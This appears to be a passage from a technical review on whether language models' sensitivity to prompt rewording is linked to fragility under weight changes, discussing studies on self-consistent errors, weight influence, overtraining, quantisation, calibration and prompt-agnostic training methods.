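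Errors that a model repeats every time it is asked may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. The prompt was the same each time, so this measures steadiness under repeated sampling. Rewording the prompt might still have changed some of the answers.

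The next table gives the AUC of several methods for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's errors on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| The model's own rating, P(True) | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.866 | 0.941 |

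The failure in the first row follows from the definition, since answers that all agree show no disagreement. The third row is more informative. The probe still detected many of the self-consistent errors, but their hidden states looked more like those of correct answers than the hidden states of varying errors did. A search for unusual internal states could therefore miss some of the same errors as a search for flips.

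Other models often don't share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. For the errors in the table, combining the two probes closed more than half of the gap between self-consistent and varying errors.

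## Do models that withstand rewording also withstand changes to their weights?

Changing a model's weights and measuring how much its performance falls tests internal fragility more directly than probes or patching do. If models are sensitive to rewording because they are fragile in general, those that withstand rewording should also withstand changes to their weights.

The two tests require a model to withstand different changes, though. Rewording leaves the weights unchanged, so it can produce only hidden states that some text produces. Changing the weights alters the computation for every input, including the original prompt.

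A model can be unaffected by rewording and still be fragile to a small change in one weight. Suppose its margin is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where the weights w are (1, 0) and the hidden state h is (2, 20), so the margin is 2. If harmless rewording changes only h₂, the margin stays at 2 however much h₂ changes. But lowering w₂ from 0 to −0.2 lowers the margin to −2 and flips the answer.

A model can also withstand changes to its weights but not rewording. Suppose the margin is the average of 100 products wᵢhᵢ, with every wᵢ equal to 1 and every hᵢ equal to 2. Independent random errors of about 0.5 in the weights mostly cancel and change the margin by about 0.1. A rewording that lowers every hᵢ by 2.5 reduces the margin from 2 to −0.5.

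The two could still be linked, because a large margin protects an answer from both rewording and weight changes. But models with larger margins could then do better on both tests even if their internals were no sturdier in any other way.

### Which weights matter most?

*Breach in the Shield* applies one measure, called first-order local influence, to both weights and inputs. An input dimension can be a pixel or one of the numbers in a token's embedding. For a very small change, the measure compares the effect on the log probability of the model's original answer with the effect on the whole distribution of answers. For a single weight w, it reduces to

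influence = (d ln P(a)/dw)² / Σ P(y) × (d ln P(y)/dw)²

where a is the original answer and the sum covers every answer option y. The formula for an input dimension is the same, with the input's value in place of w.

Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If raising a weight increases ln P(A) at a rate of 0.4 and decreases ln P(B) and ln P(C) at a rate of 0.6 each, the influence is 0.16/0.24, or 0.67. A weight that only moves probability between B and C has an influence of zero.

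A weight with the same pattern of effects at a tenth of the strength would also score 0.67, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The paper presents this invariance as an advantage, but it also means that, on a single question, the score doesn't measure how strongly a weight affects the answer. Removing weights therefore gives better evidence for the ranking.

In a case study on MMLU's geography questions, setting a random 5% of a Qwen2.5 model's weights to zero had little effect, but doing the same to the most influential 1% pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues also found that a handful of weights in OLMo-7B mattered far more than most others.

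The difference was less consistent on open-ended requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge preferred to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, after adjusting for length.

| Model | Intact | 6% removed, highest influence | 6% removed, random | 10% removed, highest influence | 10% removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 43 | 38 | 41 | 9 | 42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 19 |
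| Llama-3-8B | 42 | 40 | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41 | 3 | 35 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Removing a random 10% of the weights did considerable harm. The 42% for Llama-2-13B is odd, since the same model scored 34% with only 8% removed. The models' ranking also depends on which weights are removed. Llama-3-8B withstood the loss of its 6% most influential weights much better than Qwen2-7B did, but it did worse when both lost a random 10%. Weight fragility is therefore not a single property either, and a study of whether it is linked to prompt sensitivity could reach different conclusions depending on how the weights were damaged.

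Protecting high-influence weights can also help a little when developers merge two models by combining their weights. It raised the merged model's average accuracy by 0.9 points with one method and by up to 1.4 with another, but made almost no difference with a third.

The researchers changed the most influential 0.1% of input embedding dimensions, moving each in the direction that made the original answer less likely. Average accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 76.7% to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 82.3% to 73.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point. This doesn't test rewording, which can only select from a fixed set of token embeddings and can't adjust individual numbers within them.

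*Breach in the Shield* tests inputs and weights in separate experiments, mostly on different models, and never compares the two kinds of fragility within one model. Comparing the influence scores would also be risky. If p is the probability of the original answer, neither an input score nor a weight score can exceed (1 − p)/p, which is 0.67 when p is 0.6 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Less confident models could therefore have higher scores for both inputs and weights only because they are less confident.

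### Longer training, more sensitive weights

A model can improve while its weights become more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving on every test up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on instruction following and about 2% on ARC. It performed about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

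Fine-tuning changes weights for a purpose, so Springer and colleagues also tested random changes. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. When the noise was large enough, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose with longer pretraining, even though the models without noise were still improving.

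They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the network's error by s². It also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds about 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. The net change in the damaged network's error is

2dγ²s − s² = s × (2dγ² − s)

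If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the damaged network's error by 0.5 despite the noise, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn. Learning them makes the network more fragile because each one improves the intact network and makes the damaged one worse.

A language model is much more complicated than this network, and the effect may depend on scale. When a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, its performance after fine-tuning did not decline. Its weights may still have become more sensitive, with the gains from pretraining large enough to hide the change.

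Springer and colleagues didn't perturb prompts, but other results suggest how prompt sensitivity might change during pretraining. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that more accurate models gave more consistent answers. If extra pretraining raises accuracy and consistency while making models more sensitive to weight changes, the two kinds of fragility will move in opposite directions. But Zhang and colleagues found that instability under meaningless prefixes grew during the pretraining of Olmo 3. If prompt sensitivity follows that pattern, both kinds of fragility would rise together. Even then, the correlation across saved versions could result from longer training rather than a shared weakness.

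### Testing the same models both ways

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, come closest to a direct comparison. They tested code-writing models from four families, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They changed the prompts by capitalizing random letters, substituting synonyms, and translating the text into German and back, and they changed the weights with two kinds of random noise.

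They tested whether quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, makes models less robust. They divided the full-precision model's drop in performance by the quantised model's drop, so a ratio above 1 means the quantised model lost less performance. The quantised model was more robust in 51.59% of the prompt tests and the full-precision model in 42.86%. Quantised models also generally withstood more noise in their weights.

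Both kinds of test therefore agree in direction, which is mild evidence for a link, but the advantage in the prompt tests is small. The percentages fit 65 wins against 54 in 126 comparisons. If those are the counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The ratio can also mislead. If the full-precision model loses 2 points and the quantised model gains 1, the ratio is −2, which counts against the quantised model even though it did better.

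It is also unclear whether one of the errors Fang and colleagues describe should count as an error. Back-translation changed "given" to "specified" in a request to count the lists inside a list, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B then wrote a program that returned the length of the outer list. They treat this as a misreading, but the program gives the expected answer of 4 on the test printed with the problem.

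More importantly, comparing two versions of each model doesn't show whether the models that best withstand rewording also best withstand noise. Quantisation could slightly improve both scores in every model even if the models' rankings on the two tests were unrelated.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that models that resist adversarial changes to their inputs also tend to resist adversarial changes to their internals. They did not test ordinary rewording.

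No study appears to compare sensitivity to ordinary rewording with sensitivity to weight damage across many models. Such a study would need dozens of models with similar accuracy and confidence, and a common scale for the weight noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is half the size of a typical weight of 0.02 but a tenth of the size of a typical weight of 0.1, so without a common scale, a model could look robust only because its weights are larger.

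### Reducing sensitivity without changing the model

Another way to test the link is to train a model to be less sensitive to rewording. If prompt sensitivity and internal fragility were one property, this training should reduce both. A correlation between existing models can't settle the question, because those models differ in many other ways.

Some methods reduce prompt sensitivity without changing the model's internals. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 tasks with ten prompt formats each and measured the spread between the best and worst formats. The most successful method was Batch Calibration, which corrects a model's preference for certain answers. It averages each answer's log probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average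 from the answer's log probability on each question.

Suppose that under one format, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" on three questions are 2, 1 and −3. A second format adds 4 to each, giving 6, 5 and 1, so the model's answer to the third question flips from "no" to "yes". Subtracting the new average, 4, restores the original values and removes the flip without changing the model's weights or hidden states.

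Batch Calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. Where the spread fell, much of the sensitivity must have come from a shift that affected many questions alike, so the lower spread is not evidence of sturdier internals. The correction works less well when one answer is correct much more often than the others, because it pushes the model towards using all answers about equally. When the researchers made 90% of the examples in each task belong to one class, its performance dropped more than that of any other method.

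Fine-tuning on varied formats was less successful, even though it changes the model. Seleznyov and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters this way and compared them with the original models given two worked examples. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread fell significantly on only one model, rose on another and did not change significantly on the other six. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises different answers to the same question in different formats, gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than training on varied formats alone. The study measured only outputs, so it can't show whether the training changed the models' internal fragility.

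### Training on conflicting templates

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) developed a training method intended to keep a model's answers to individual questions from flipping when the prompt changes. When a model trains on several templates for the same question, each template produces its own gradient, a set of adjustments to every weight. Ordinary training averages these gradients, so opposing ones partly cancel.

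Prompt-TIES, one of the thesis's two new methods, sets the smallest fifth of each template's gradients to zero. For each weight, it then finds which sign has the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three templates give a weight gradients of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4, the ordinary average is 0.2. The positive total is larger, so Prompt-TIES averages only 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.5. The second method, Prompt-DARE, discards a random fifth of the gradients and scales up the rest to compensate, then combines them in the same way.

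Sadrieh trained two small models (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B) and two 8-billion-parameter models from the same families on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets of task types they had not seen in training, with 5 to 15 templates each. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of a question's score across templates, averaged over the questions the model solved with at least one template.

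In the two small models, both new methods roughly halved this variance compared with the other training methods. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, which used LoRA adapters. Sadrieh suggests that the adapters' gradients don't share a coordinate system, so combining them one weight at a time doesn't work.

Part of the improvement could come from consistent failure. A question that a model answers correctly under one of five templates has a variance of 0.16. If training makes the model fail under all five, the question is excluded from the average, and the measured variance may fall. In one of the thesis's examples, an ordinarily trained Llama-3.2-1B was especially inconsistent on six questions. The Prompt-TIES version answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong every time. Prompt-TIES also reduced this model's overall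 accuracy somewhat, although Qwen3-0.6B became both more consistent and more accurate.

The new methods barely changed the gap between the best and worst templates, which was still between 34% and 57% of average performance across the training methods. The two results are compatible because the best template often differs from question to question. The gap between the best and worst templates' average scores is about 54% smaller than the gap on a typical question. Training can reduce these question-by-question differences without helping the templates that are poor overall.

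*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a shorter paper on the same project, reports that simple changes to the training data improved small models' scores under the worst templates. Training on many templates, with only one in each batch, raised Llama-3.2-1B's score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the correct answer. Several kinds of training on many templates lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score under the worst template.

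### Did the training change the internals?

Unlike the comparison of formatting methods, the thesis measured something inside the models, the gradients produced by different prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the weights. If the signs were random, five templates would conflict on about 94% of the weights, so there was much less conflict than chance would predict. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which fits the idea that these layers depend more on a prompt's surface form. However, conflicting gradients describe what would happen during the next step of training and don't measure how easily the finished model breaks when its weights change.

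The hidden-state results bear more directly on internal fragility. CoIN, an existing training method, adds an objective that makes hidden states more similar for the same question under different templates and less similar for different questions. To test this, the researchers took the average cosine similarity between hidden states for versions of the same question and subtracted the average for different questions. A larger difference means that the hidden states depend more on the question and less on the template.

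Sadrieh and Štefánik measured a difference of 0.74–0.79 for CoIN at the last token of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its objective, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. But the model has to choose its answer before it reaches that token. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 in the Qwen models, and in the Llama models CoIN did worse than the best of the simpler methods.

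Sadrieh then moved the objective to the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The difference at that token rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both. But the variance across templates stayed the same or increased slightly, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.4 points in Qwen3-0.6B.

This is good evidence against one simple account of prompt sensitivity, that answers change because rewording moves the hidden states too far apart. The training brought the hidden states for different wordings of a question closer together, relative to those of other questions, but the sensitivity remained. One reason may be that cosine similarity covers all directions in the hidden state, while the answer depends on only some of them. The experiment used only two small models, with settings borrowed from earlier work, so a better-tuned version might still succeed.

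The thesis did not test whether any of the training made the weights more robust to noise, but its trained models are public, so other researchers could test this by adding noise to them. The fairest comparison would be Prompt-TIES against ordinary averaging on the same batches, since both use the same questions and templates. Comparing Prompt-TIES with training on a single template would be less informative, because training on several templates also takes several times as many steps, which could itself change how sensitive the weights are. If prompt sensitivity and weight fragility were one property, the small Prompt-TIES models should lose less performance than their counterparts under the same noise.
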